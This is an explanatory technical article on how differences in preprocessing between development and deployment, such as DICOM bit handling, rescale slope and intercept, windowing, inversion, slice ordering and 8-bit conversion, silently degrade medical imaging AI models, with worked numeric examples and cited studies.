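# Preprocessing differences between development and deployment as a cause of silent failure in medical imaging AI

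## What happens to a scan before a model sees it, and why can a difference go unnoticed?

A medical imaging model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a scan and returns a finding, such as the probability of a bleed, the outline of a tumour or a length in millimetres. The model works only on a grid of numbers of a fixed size and scale. Other software makes that grid from the file in the hospital's archive. It decodes the file, converts the values to physical units, resizes the image, rescales its brightness and sometimes removes parts of it. These steps form the preprocessing pipeline.

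Developers train and test a model with one preprocessing pipeline, but the clinic may run another, perhaps a rewritten version or a vendor's own code. A preprocessing mismatch occurs when the two pipelines turn the same file into different numbers. The model still returns an answer when its input differs in this way. A silent failure occurs when that answer is wrong or degraded but arrives in the normal form, with no error or warning.

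### From the archive to the array

A head CT scan, for example, goes through several steps before it reaches a model. Hospital archives keep scans in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. Each DICOM file contains pixel data and a header on how to interpret them. One file usually holds one slice (Muschelli, 2019, *Recommendations for Processing Head CT Data*), so a scan is a folder of files. Researchers commonly convert the folder into a single NIfTI file, a simpler format that holds the whole volume. A typical volume is 512 × 512 × 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each about 0.42 × 0.42 × 5 mm (Dhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *Application of Machine Learning to Automated Analysis of Cerebral Edema*).

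Even the conversion involves choices. Radiographers sometimes tilt the scanner's frame to reduce radiation to the eyes, which skews the stack of slices. The converter dcm2niix, which Muschelli recommends, then writes both a corrected and an uncorrected volume, and the next program can read either one.

The stored integers must then be converted to Hounsfield units (HU), the CT scale of X-ray attenuation, on which water is 0 and air is about −1000. For an ordinary CT image, the current standard, DICOM (2026), defines the HU value as the stored value times a slope plus an intercept, both given in the header. Kitware's *DICOM Rescale Intercept / Rescale Slope and ITK* explains that the intercept is usually negative because CT files commonly hold unsigned integers, which cannot go below zero. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1024, a stored value of 1064 converts to 40 HU, a normal value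 for brain tissue.

From this point on, pipelines differ more. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) describes the full pipeline for a model trained on about 360,000 scans from NYU Langone, a New York hospital. The pipeline turns every volume to the same orientation and resamples it, using interpolation to compute the image on a new grid of voxels 1 mm on each side. A scan with 5 mm slices gains about four interpolated slices for every one the scanner produced.

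The software then applies a window, which is the range of values it spreads over the available grey levels. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* gives the usual rule. A window of level L and width W runs from L − W/2 to L + W/2. Values inside it map linearly to shades of grey, and values outside it become pure black or white. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value v inside the window becomes (v − L + W/2) / W. The NYU pipeline applies three windows and stacks the results as three channels, like the red, green and blue of a photograph. The first has level 40 and width 80, so it covers 0 to 80 HU and puts brain tissue of 40 HU at 0.5. The third, for bone, covers −800 to 2000 HU. Finally, the software crops the volume to 192 voxels a side and shrinks it to 96, so the network receives an array of 3 × 96 × 96 × 96 numbers.

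The order of the steps matters as well as their settings. Take a point halfway between a brain voxel of 40 HU and a bone voxel of 1000 HU. If linear interpolation comes before windowing, it gives 520 HU, which the brain window clips to 1.0. If windowing comes first, it clips the bone to 80 HU, and interpolation then gives 60 HU, or 0.75. If a written description omits the order, two programmers could both follow it and produce images that differ along the whole inner edge of the skull.

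Other head CT models preprocess scans differently. *A Non-contrast Head CT Foundation Model for Comprehensive Neuro-Trauma Triage* (2025) uses the same three windows but a grid with spacing of 1 mm within each slice and 4 mm between slices. *Deep Slice Interpolation for Reducing Through-Plane Anisotropy and Noise in Head CT* (2026) uses a single window of level 44 and width 128, and its model was trained only on values within that range. All three approaches are reasonable, but switching a model from one to another would require retraining.

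### Defining and measuring a mismatch

Let x be the stored file, P a pipeline and f the trained model. Developers trained f on P_dev(x), the output of the development pipeline, and the clinic runs it on P_dep(x), the output of the deployment pipeline. The effect of the mismatch on one file is

f(P_dep(x)) − f(P_dev(x)).

Both terms use the same x, so neither the scanner nor the patient can explain the difference. This distinguishes a preprocessing mismatch from the better-known loss of accuracy on images from an unfamiliar scanner. Anyone with access to both pipelines can also compute the effect without knowing the diagnosis. The subtraction shows that the output changed, but not which output is right. Still, the model's published accuracy applies to f with P_dev, and there may be no evidence of how accurate f is with P_dep.

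Comparing a model's performance at two hospitals does not isolate the effect of a preprocessing mismatch, because patients, scanners and software may all differ. Running the new hospital's files through the development pipeline would show how much of the performance loss came from the mismatch, because that part would disappear.

*CT-PrepAgent* (2026) is about software that chooses CT preparation steps automatically. The paper counts two pipelines as equivalent only if they use the same voxel spacing, intensity transformation, cropping, orientation, label interpolation and software version, and so produce an identical prepared file.

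Three measures recur in studies of how a mismatch affects performance. For models that sort patients into ill and healthy, researchers mostly report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, explains it as the chance that a positive example gets a higher score than a negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, a mismatch that lowered every patient's score without changing their order would leave it unchanged, even if some sick patients fell below the threshold for an alert.

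The usual measure for models that draw outlines is Dice overlap, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. It runs from 0 to 1 and is sensitive to image processing. In *The LUMirage*, Jena, Chaudhari and Gee (2025) changed only the interpolation of the label maps, from linear to nearest-neighbour, and one method's Dice score fell by about 0.10.

For models that return a measurement, the mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between prediction and reference. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports that, with the same ultrasound images and the same trained models, this error was 16.59 mm when the software kept each image's proportions and 49.45 mm when it squeezed the image to fit.

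### Why nothing crashes

Suppose the deployed software leaves out the intercept. It then applies the windows to the stored value 1064 as though it were 1064 HU. In the first channel, brain tissue that should be 0.5 becomes 1.0, as does nearly everything else in the head. In the bone channel, brain tissue becomes 0.67 instead of 0.30. The array still has 3 × 96 × 96 × 96 numbers, all between 0 and 1, and would pass any check of its shape and type. A neural network multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, and the last step of a typical classifier turns any result into probabilities that sum to 1.

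A model's confidence may stay high even when a change to the image makes its prediction wrong. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) use a narrower definition of silent failure, a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. They tested nine ways of scoring confidence on classifiers for chest X-rays, skin photographs, cell microscopy and lung nodules on CT, after altering the images' brightness, blur, shape and noise. None reliably prevented silent failures. Their main measure is roughly the error rate among the predictions kept, averaged over increasingly strict confidence cut-offs. With the standard score, the highest class probability, this measure rose under these alterations from 13.3% to 55.6% on the microscopy images, but only from 6.7% to 8.2% on the lung nodules. Brightness is the alteration closest to a windowing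 error, and in one of their examples, brightening the image made a malignant nodule look benign.

A confidence score can stay almost the same when an image changes, for a geometrical reason. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, studied classifiers of everyday photographs. One common network represents an image as 768 numbers just before its final step, and the confidence score reduces these to one. Around any given image, a small change in 767 of the 768 possible directions leaves that score unchanged to a first approximation. This applies only to small changes, so a gross error could well raise or lower the confidence. A more accurate model also doesn't necessarily give better warnings. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), an audit of six models that answer questions about brain MRI, found that the most accurate model was also the most overconfident when wrong.

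Preprocessing mismatches vary widely in size. The largest, such as an inverted grey scale or wrong units, change almost every value in the image. A person who looked at the model's input array would spot them at once, but in routine use nobody looks at it, because the radiologist sees the original scan in a viewer that does its own conversion.

Some errors are visible in only part of the array. Software that removes the skull or headrest from a scan commonly sets the deleted region to 0, but Muschelli warns that on CT, 0 HU is a real value, that of water. In the brain channel, which uses the 0 to 80 HU window, the deleted region is black, just like air, so a check of that channel alone would find nothing wrong. The error is visible in the bone window, where air is black but the deleted region is a mid-grey of 0.29.

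A different interpolation routine may alter each value only slightly. Most outputs will hardly change, but a patient whose output is close to the decision threshold can be classified differently. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) reports experiments in which predictions disagreed even though the trained model and the input stayed fixed and only the software and graphics processors running the calculation changed. These experiments changed how a computer evaluates f and left P alone, but they suggest that even rounding differences, which are about as small as numerical differences get, can change a prediction.

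### Choosing a pipeline and changing one

Much of the research on preprocessing compares pipelines by training a model with each, testing each model with its own pipeline, and reporting which did best. *How We Won the ISLES'24 Challenge by Preprocessing* (2025) describes stripping the skull from CT scans and tuning the intensity windows to improve a model for a stroke segmentation contest. *CT-PrepAgent* reports gains of up to 0.06 in Dice over standard recipes on one dataset, and no clear gain on two others. These results help in choosing a pipeline, but each model was trained on images prepared the same way as its test images. Even if two pipelines perform equally well in such a comparison, that doesn't make it safe to train with one and deploy with the other.

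Jena and colleagues tested a network called VFA, which aligns one brain scan with another, on scans prepared differently from its training data. Its developers had trained it on volumes of 192 × 160 × 224 voxels. Jena and colleagues first ran it on volumes of 208 × 256 × 256, which contained the same brains with more padding around them. The program ran normally, and the only sign of trouble was that the alignment was much worse than they expected. Cropping the padding away restored the performance. They also tried the scans in another orientation, which seems a more drastic change than extra padding but made no significant difference. The size of an effect is therefore hard to guess from how drastic the change looks.

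*A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* (2026) compares mismatched and matched preprocessing on eleven sets of very small medical images. The test images were 28 pixels wide, enlarged to 64. A network trained on sharp 64-pixel originals reached an average score of 0.568 on them (macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms over all classes, with 1 as the best value). The same kind of network reached 0.733 after training on images that had been shrunk and enlarged in the same way, because these matched the test images even though they were less sharp. The score rose from 0.54 to 0.91 on tissue slides but only from 0.34 to 0.40 on photographs of the retina. This is not quite the subtraction defined above, since the training changed between the two runs, but it shows how much consistency alone can improve the score.

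### Training-serving skew, and why hospitals are exposed to it

Software engineers encountered this problem in web services, where they call it training-serving skew ("serving" is the live use of a model). Zinkevich defines it as a difference between performance in training and in serving, and lists three causes: the two pipelines handle data differently, the data change over time, or the model's output feeds back into its input. Google's course for developers uses the term feature skew when the processing code differs, and preprocessing mismatch is the imaging version of feature skew. Zinkevich's test is that the same example should give exactly the same result in training and in serving. If it does not, there is probably an engineering error.

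Few teams ran such a test, even at Google. For *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues interviewed 36 machine learning teams there and called the check for skew perhaps the "most important and least implemented" of their 28 tests. They write that skew can arise when researchers keep code flexible for experiments and engineers then rewrite it to run fast. They also noticed that teams working only with images or audio felt that many of the data tests did not apply to them.

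Medical imaging has the same rewriting problem, since a model that began as a research script has to become a product inside a hospital network, often in another programming language. Public datasets also often come already converted, so a developer may never handle the kind of raw files that the clinic will send. Muschelli notes that teaching sites such as Radiopaedia offer many head CT cases as JPEG pictures, which have lost both the Hounsfield units and the pixel size. Input conventions can also be hard to guess. The models in TorchXRayVision, a widely used library for chest X-rays, take values from −1024 to 1024, so a user with an ordinary 8-bit picture, with values from 0 to 255, has to convert it first. Vendors generally keep their pipelines closed, so a hospital has no second array to compare.

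Scans can be prepared differently even within a single published study. In *Deep learning-based multiclass segmentation in aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage*, researchers prepared the head CTs from their own hospital in Berlin with an automatic tool, which kept slices of about 5 mm. They prepared the scans from a second hospital by hand in another program, with slices of 2 mm. A difference in accuracy between the two hospitals could therefore come from the patients, the scanners or the preparation, and a reader could not identify the cause from the accuracy figures alone.

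## How can one DICOM file turn into different numbers?

A DICOM file stores whole numbers in an encoding that suited the machine, rather than the picture a radiologist sees. The DICOM specialist David Clunie (2010) wrote in *Excluding DICOM pixel (padding) values in pipeline*, a post to developers, that the form of the stored numbers "has no inherent significance in and of itself".

Toolkits differ in how much of the conversion they do. The usual command in pydicom, a widely used Python library, returns the stored numbers. ITK, the toolkit that Kitware describes, applies the slope and intercept when it loads the file. A developer who switches between them has to add or remove that step.

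For each image, a program has to read the bits, convert the values to physical units, apply a window or lookup table if the image needs one, and work out which end of the scale is white. For a CT or MRI volume, it also has to put the slices in order. Each step can introduce different errors.

### Bits and signs

Three header fields describe how each pixel's value is stored. Bits Allocated is the number of bits each pixel takes up, Bits Stored is the number that carry its value, and High Bit is the position of the highest bit of that value. For CT, DICOM requires 16 bits allocated and 12 to 16 stored. High Bit must be one less than Bits Stored, so the value occupies the lowest of the allocated bits.

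Other images can store the pixel value in the high bits. LEADTOOLS's *pixel data encoding of related data elements*, a software vendor's page, gives the example of 12 stored bits with a High Bit of 15, which leaves the four lowest bits without pixel data. A program that ignores High Bit would read a value of 1064 in such a file as 1064 × 16 = 17,024. The factor of 16 cancels out if the next step rescales each image by its own minimum and maximum, but a fixed window would turn nearly the whole image white.

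A fourth field, Pixel Representation, is 0 for unsigned values and 1 for signed ones. Computers normally store a negative number by adding it to a power of two, so −1000 in 16 bits becomes 65,536 − 1000 = 64,536. A program that treats the file as unsigned therefore reads air, which is −1000 HU, as 64,536. Zero and positive values do not change, so brain tissue at 40 HU still looks normal, while the air around the head and the fat under the scalp turn white.

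The same mistake is harder to spot in a 12-bit file, where −1000 becomes 4096 − 1000 = 3096. This is a plausible CT value for very dense bone or metal, so a check for impossible values might not catch it.

The opposite mistake is to read unsigned values as signed. In a 16-bit file, 40,000 then becomes −25,536, and one of the brighter areas becomes one of the darkest. Values below 32,768 are read correctly, so a developer who tests only on 12-bit files will never see the bug. Bit depth can vary even within a single collection. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports bit depths from 10 to 16 in VinDr-CXR, a public test set of 3,000 chest radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi.

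### The 2019 haemorrhage contest

In 2019 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a Kaggle contest to detect five types of bleeding on head CT. Some files in the dataset had misleading pixel values, a problem that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the deep learning library fastai, described in a notebook called "Some DICOM Gotchas to be Aware Of". According to morganmcg1, in *[2/4][Kaggle] Data Prep*, the notebook shows unexpected distributions of pixel values in some images and provides code to correct them. asvcode (2020), in notes on fastai's medical imaging tools, recommends the notebook for its explanation of why the DICOM fields Bits Stored and Pixel Representation matter.

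These two fields determine whether a stored 3096 means metal or air. If a file contains negative values but its header marks them as unsigned, even a program that follows the header will misread them. One general fix for such a 12-bit file is to subtract 4096 from every value of 2048 or more, which turns 3096 back into −1000. This works only if no real value in the file exceeds 2047, but dense bone or metal can produce higher values.

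The team that came second, NoBrainer, shared its code, and morganmcg1 concluded from reading it that the team's rescaling "probably suffered" from the anomalies. Nobody reran the model with corrected images to check this. The team's high placing suggests that the damage within the contest was limited, as one would expect if the same errors affected both the training and test images. A hospital that gave the same model correctly encoded scans would introduce a preprocessing mismatch.

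Like many participants, NoBrainer saved time by converting the DICOM files to JPEG once, before training. This makes decoding errors permanent. The JPEG lacks the header that would reveal them, and anyone who trains on the converted files gets the same errors.

### Slope and intercept

A missing intercept turns the whole brain white, so most people would notice it if they looked at the converted image. Other errors in the same step occur only with certain files, so they can go unnoticed in testing.

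Software can apply DICOM's rescale formula in the wrong order. The formula multiplies the stored value by the slope and then adds the intercept. In *dcm support in fastai v1*, a forum thread, a user shared code that adds the intercept before multiplying by the slope. The order makes no difference when the slope is 1, as it is in many CT files. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1024, a stored value of 2128 should give 1064 − 1024 = 40 HU, but the reversed order gives (2128 − 1024) × 0.5 = 552 HU, which looks like bone. The shared code also truncates the slope to a whole number, so a slope of 0.5 becomes 0 and every pixel comes out as 0 HU, the value of water.

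Code can also produce wrong values if it applies the usual intercept of −1024 to every file instead of reading the intercept from each one. For CT images made with more than one X-ray energy, DICOM recommends an intercept of −1024 if the file stores 12 bits and −8192 if it stores 16. Tissue of 40 HU is then stored as 1064 in one file and 8232 in the other. Code that always subtracts 1024 would convert 8232 to 7208 HU instead of 40.

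The two encodings also differ in the range of values they can store. Twelve bits with an intercept of −1024 cover only −1024 to 3071 HU, but titanium can reach 15,000 HU or more, and some sharply reconstructed images contain values below −4000 HU. Clipping such values to 12 bits loses them permanently, and according to the standard, this can disrupt later processing.

A program can also apply the conversion twice. If a toolkit has already turned 1064 into 40 and the developer's code subtracts 1024 again, brain tissue ends up at −984 HU, close to the value for air. This can happen when someone replaces the library that reads the files but keeps the code written for the old one.

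Some files have no slope or intercept. *DICOM Datasets* (asvcode, 2020) describes a set of 250 DICOM radiographs, included with fastai, that lacks both fields and has values from 0 to 255, and compares it with a CT set whose values run from −2000 to 2000. Programmers often handle a missing field by assuming a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. This is safe for ordinary digital radiographs, for which DICOM (2024) allows no other values, but wrong for a CT scan that has lost these fields or keeps them somewhere the program doesn't look. The newer type of CT file, which holds many slices, stores the slope and intercept in a nested part of the header, so a program that searches only the top level doesn't find them and continues with 1 and 0.

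CT files also don't always contain Hounsfield units. DICOM requires them only for original images, and it exempts localizers (the overview images taken to plan a scan) and multi-energy acquisitions. A multi-energy scanner can also produce maps of electron density, and in one recommended encoding water has a stored value of about 334. A program that treated such a map as an ordinary CT scan would read water as 334 HU, which is in the range of bone. The header has a field for the units, Rescale Type, but code that only applies the rescale slope and intercept does not check it.

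The *Medical Imaging AI/ML Engineering Guide* from the consultancy Innolitics lists Hounsfield calibration among the steps that developers often ignore or apply inconsistently. This is a practitioner's impression, but it fits the various ways the step can go wrong.

### Padding

CT scanners reconstruct a circular area, but DICOM images must be rectangular, so the scanner fills the corners with a padding value that appears nowhere in the real image. The scanner can record this value in the header. DICOM defines the padding value in terms of the stored numbers, before any rescaling.

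Suppose a file has an intercept of −1024 and stores padding as 0. Conversion changes the padding to −1024 HU. A program that converts first and then removes every pixel equal to 0 would leave the padding in place and delete pixels with the density of water, including some of the fluid in the brain.

Padding also distorts any step that uses the lowest or highest value in the image. In an example from the DICOM standard, the real image runs from −1024 to 3191 and the padding is −2000. If a program scales only the real values to a range of 0 to 1, tissue of 40 HU becomes (40 + 1024) / 4215 = 0.25. If it includes the padding, the same tissue becomes (40 + 2000) / 5191 = 0.39. The standard uses the example to illustrate a different problem, which occurs when software converts the file to unsigned numbers by adding 1024 and clipping negative results to 0. The padding and the darkest real pixels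 then have the same value, so no program can separate them afterward.

### Lookup tables and inversion

The remaining header settings concern display. Digital X-ray detectors record a very wide range of intensities (DICOM, 2026, guidance on display functions), so a viewer has to select the part that matters for the diagnosis. To do this, the file can supply a window or a value-of-interest lookup table (VOI LUT), which lists the brightness to show for each input value. The mapping in the table need not be linear.

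The instruction "apply the VOI LUT" is still ambiguous. Under the DICOM standard, one file can contain several windows and several tables as alternative views, and a viewer may apply only one at a time. DICOM also defines three formulas for applying a window, two linear and one S-shaped. Radiologists can switch between views or override the stored settings, but a preprocessing script usually takes the first entry. Two files with identical stored pixels but different default windows will therefore give the model different arrays.

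The last setting is polarity. In DICOM, MONOCHROME1 means that the lowest value should appear white, and MONOCHROME2 means that it should appear black. To give all radiographs the same polarity, a pipeline has to invert the MONOCHROME1 files by subtracting each value from the maximum. If it doesn't, the model receives those images as photographic negatives, with dark bones and bright lungs.

Inversion has to come after windowing, because the standard defines polarity for values that have already been through the display transformation. Take a 12-bit MONOCHROME1 radiograph with a window from 500 to 2500 and a lung pixel stored as 2200. Windowing gives 0.85, and inversion then gives 0.15, a dark grey that is normal for lung. If the program inverts first, 2200 becomes 4095 − 2200 = 1895, and windowing then gives 0.70, a light grey. The heart is still brighter than the lung, as it should be,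 so even someone who looked at the image might take it for a hazy but genuine X-ray.

The result also depends on the maximum the program subtracts from. If the file uses only 12 bits but the program subtracts from 65,535, the largest 16-bit number, all the results lie between 61,440 and 65,535. Dividing by 65,535 then makes the whole picture nearly white.

CT files may also use MONOCHROME1, but their stored values don't need to be inverted, because the slope and intercept already convert them to Hounsfield units. A program written for radiographs might invert them anyway, turning a stored 1064 into 4095 − 1064 = 3031. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1024, the brain would then come out at 2007 HU instead of 40 HU.

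*MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026), which describes a prototype reporting system, warns that skipping the rescaling, the lookup table or the inversion silently trains a model on images that no radiologist would recognise. The paper does not measure this effect. Its test used small images from a public benchmark, which never went through the system's DICOM reader.

An inverted image would probably still cause trouble. Chapagai and colleagues varied their training images to make their networks more robust, but changed brightness and contrast by at most 15%. Inversion reverses the order of every grey level, so an inverted image is far outside the range of images used to train those networks.

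### One radiograph through three pipelines

Three recent papers on chest X-ray models describe different ways of decoding a file. Chapagai and colleagues applied the rescaling and then the VOI LUT, inverted MONOCHROME1 images, and stretched the result so that its minimum and maximum spanned the 256 grey levels of an 8-bit image. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, took the stored values from pydicom, inverted MONOCHROME1 images and applied the same kind of stretch, but doesn't mention a lookup table. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, trained MAIRA-X, a model that drafts radiology reports, on 2.4 million examinations from the Mayo Clinic, and describe only the stretch to 8 bits using each image's minimum and maximum.

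The table shows these differences for one imaginary file, a MONOCHROME1 radiograph with stored values from 0 to 4000 and a header window from 500 to 2500. One pixel in the lung has the value 2200 and one in the heart has 800. The last column adds a border of padding with the value 65,535, which DICOM recommends for unsigned 16-bit MONOCHROME1 images when the relation between pixel value and X-ray intensity is unknown.

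| Pipeline, following the written description | Lung | Heart | Lung and heart with a padded border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapagai and colleagues | 38 | 217 | 38 and 217 |
| Buturović | 115 | 204 | 246 and 252 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 140 | 51 | 9 and 3 |

In the first pipeline, 179 grey levels separate the heart from the lung. In the second, the difference is 89, because the stretch also covers stored values that the window would have cut off. The third produces a negative image. MAIRA-X may never have received such images, since software could have inverted the files in a step the paper doesn't mention. But an engineer who rebuilt the pipeline from the paper's description would produce them.

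The padded border has no effect in the first pipeline, because the window clips it before the stretch. In the other two it sets the maximum, so the stretch squeezes the whole chest into a few neighbouring grey levels. A metal marker or a burned-in label could do the same to a lesser degree. Sharma and colleagues also report that the Mayo Clinic's software covered identifying text with black or white boxes. If it did so before the stretch, a box could set an image's minimum or maximum, and images in live use might have no boxes.

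Sharma and colleagues also removed 215,767 outlying images before training, including all-black and all-white images and those with extreme intensities. If the hospital doesn't run the same filter on new scans, the model will receive kinds of images that its developers removed.

None of these papers was designed to compare decoding methods, but the study by Chapagai and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. They trained two networks on ChestX-ray14, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) distributes as PNG images already decoded from the original files. They then tested the networks on the Hanoi files, which they decoded themselves. One network's average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 on the NIH images to 0.893 on the Hanoi images, so their decoding was evidently close enough for that network to rank patients well.

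The decision thresholds carried over less predictably. With thresholds set on NIH images, the other network detected 20% of lung fibrosis cases in the NIH test set and 45% in Hanoi. The labels, patients and X-ray machines also differed between the two sites, so the decoding may explain some or none of this difference.

### Slice order, orientation and NIfTI

DICOM orders the pixels within an image from left to right along each row and from the top row to the bottom, but it doesn't set an order for the slice files in a folder. Each file's header gives the slice's position in the patient, and a program should sort by that. If it sorts by file name instead, and the names have no leading zeros, a 32-slice head scan begins with slices 1, 10, 11 and 12. Each slice looks normal by itself, but the volume is out of anatomical order.

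Left and right can also get swapped. DICOM measures positions towards the patient's left, back and head, whereas NIfTI measures them towards the right, front and head. A point 30 mm to the left of the centre is therefore at +30 in DICOM and −30 in NIfTI. A NIfTI file contains a matrix that maps positions in the array to positions in the patient, and a program that loads the array but ignores the matrix can produce a mirror image. Because a head is nearly symmetrical, the mirroring is hard to notice in a brain scan, even though a bleed would appear on the wrong side.

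How much an accidental left–right flip matters depends on the model. Chapagai and colleagues ran their networks on each radiograph and its mirror image and averaged the two results, so a flip would not change the output. MAIRA-X reports which side a catheter or tube is on, so a flip could cause it to report the wrong side.

Slice order matters less for a model that processes each slice separately. Erickson and Salehi (2026), in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, gave general-purpose models one chest CT slice at a time and took the highest probability for each finding across all slices. Reversing the stack would hardly change that maximum, but it could change the output of a network that processes the whole volume at once.

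Conversion to NIfTI also discards most of the DICOM header, including the polarity and the suggested windows, and can also lose the slope and intercept. Erickson and Salehi used CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT volumes in NIfTI format. Where volumes contained raw stored values, they converted these to Hounsfield units using the slope and intercept from the collection's separate metadata. Someone who downloaded only the volumes could easily miss this step.

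Their lung window has a level of −600 and a width of 1500, so it covers −1350 to 150 HU. Healthy lung at −850 HU should appear at 0.33, a dark grey. If the user leaves out an intercept of −1024, the same lung has a value of 174 and turns white, along with all the soft tissue. Even the air outside the body appears at about 0.92, so almost nothing remains visible. If a user applies an intercept of −1024 to a volume already in Hounsfield units, muscle at 50 HU drops to −974 and appears at 0.25, darker than healthy lung should be.

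### The scale the model expects

After these steps, the array still has to match the model's input scale. Most image libraries use values from 0 to 1, but TorchXRayVision uses −1024 to 1024. For TorchXRayVision, an 8-bit value v has to become v × 2048 / 255 − 1024, so that black is −1024 and white is 1024.

If a user passes in an image with values from 0 to 1, it covers less than a two-thousandth of the expected range of −1024 to 1024, and the model receives an almost uniform mid-grey. An image with values from 0 to 255 covers an eighth of the range, from mid-grey to slightly lighter, so the chest is still present but at an eighth of its normal contrast. Checking that all values fall within the expected range would miss both errors, but checking that they also come near both ends of it would catch them.

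## How much do CT windowing and bit depth matter?

A pipeline can convert a CT file to Hounsfield units (HU) correctly and still give the model the wrong image. A 12-bit CT image can hold 4,096 values, while an 8-bit image has 256 grey levels. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation* (Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina, 2026) explains that CT images are reduced to 8 bits because most of the networks were designed for everyday photographs, with values from 0 to 255. The window determines which part of the HU scale gets those 256 levels and how many HU share each one.

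### From Hounsfield units to grey levels

To get a grey level g for an 8-bit image, most pipelines multiply the usual windowing formula by 255, where v is the HU value, L the level and W the width:

g = 255 × (v − L + W/2) / W

The scaled values also have to be converted to whole numbers. *SliceWorld* (2026), which describes a model that drafts chest CT reports, clips the values to the window, scales them to 0–255 and casts them to 8-bit integers. A cast normally drops the fraction. If a programmer rounds to the nearest whole number instead, about half the voxels inside the window will be one level higher.

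The default linear formula in the DICOM standard is slightly different:

g = 255 × ((v − (L − 0.5)) / (W − 1) + 0.5)

DICOM's default formula treats the width as a count of whole numbers, so a level of 40 and a width of 80 cover the 80 values from 0 to 79 HU, whereas the first formula runs from 0 to 80. The two agree at the bottom of the window and differ by up to 255/W grey levels near the top, where W is the width. The difference is about 3 levels at a width of 80 and less than a fifth of a level at 1500. DICOM also includes the first formula, under the name LINEAR_EXACT, but software should use it only when the file's header specifies it.

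DICOM's S-shaped alternative to linear windowing is g = 255 / (1 + exp(−4(v − L)/W)). Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina report that an earlier haemorrhage detector did better with three windows and a curve of this kind than with a single window. If a model trained on the DICOM curve receives linearly windowed images in a brain window (level 40, width 80), grey matter at 37 HU still comes out at about 118, but water drops from 30 to 0 and tissue at 80 HU rises from 225 to 255. A check of grey matter alone would miss the difference.

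With the first formula, one grey level spans W/255 HU, which is about 0.3 HU at a window width of 80 and 5.9 HU at a width of 1500.

### The same blood in two windows

In the brain window, grey matter at 37 HU and fresh blood at 65 HU become grey levels 118 and 207, so the blood stands out clearly. In a lung window (level −600, width 1500), they become 236 and 241, only 5 levels apart and both nearly white. A model that learned to find bleeding in brain-window images would have little contrast to use in lung-window images.

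CT windows with the same name can cover different HU ranges. *RadAgent* (2026), about an AI agent that reads chest CT using software tools, lists a bone preset that covers −450 to 1050 HU. The bone window in *SliceWorld* covers −350 to 1150 HU, and the one in the New York head CT model covers −800 to 2000 HU. Bone at 300 HU gets a grey level of about 128 in the first window, 111 in the second and 100 in the third.

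### What clipping removes for good

The brain window turns everything at or below 0 HU black, so air at −1000, fat at −100 and water at 0 all become the same grey level. At the other end, a calcification of 130 HU and the skull at 1000 HU both become 255. No later adjustment of brightness or contrast can separate the tissues within either group, because it changes equal grey levels in the same way.

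A window that is too wide does less permanent damage. Software can stretch the 0–80 HU part of a lung-window image so that blood and grey matter are again roughly 90 grey levels apart. But the lung window stored that range in only about 14 grey levels, and stretching can't add more, whereas a brain window applied directly to whole-number HU values gives 81.

Adjusting an image after clipping can also produce pictures that no window would give. Darkening a brain-window image by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, should have the same effect as raising the window by 16 HU. Blood at 64 HU falls from 0.8 to 0.6 either way. But bone falls from 1.0 to 0.8, the value blood had before, whereas raising the window would have left it at 1.0. Østmo, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2025) object to this order of steps in *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT*. They point out that nnU-Net,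 Unetr and Swin-Unetr, three well-known systems for outlining organs and tumours, all clip first and vary the brightness afterwards during training.

### Bit depth

CT values are usually whole numbers of HU. A window 80 HU wide contains 81 values, and an 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, so each value keeps its own level. Values start to share levels once the window is wider than 255 HU. At a width of 1500 HU, about six values share each level, and rounding changes a value by at most 2.9 HU, which is generally less than the noise in a chest scan.

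The damage is much greater if software reduces the image to 8 bits before applying the window. Spreading the whole 12-bit range over 256 levels leaves 16 HU per level. Blood and grey matter are then only one or two levels apart, and a brain window applied afterwards covers only five or six levels. The final array can be 8-bit whichever step comes first, so its data type does not show the order.

Radiographs have no Hounsfield scale, but a similar mistake can happen with them. A common way to reduce a 16-bit image to 8 bits is to divide by 256. If the file uses only 12 of its 16 bits, the largest possible value, 4095, becomes 15, and the image is almost black with 16 shades. If the next step rescales each image using its own minimum and maximum, the brightness returns to normal but the image still has only 16 shades. A 10-bit file would end up with 4 shades and a full 16-bit file with 256.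 The Hanoi radiographs have bit depths from 10 to 16, so a single script could produce all of these results from one collection.

Leaving out the clipping step causes a different error. An 8-bit integer can't exceed 255, and in many programs larger values wrap around to start again from 0. In the brain window, bone at 1000 HU scales to 3187, which wraps to 115. Grey matter is at 117 after the same conversion, so that part of the skull appears almost the same shade as the brain.

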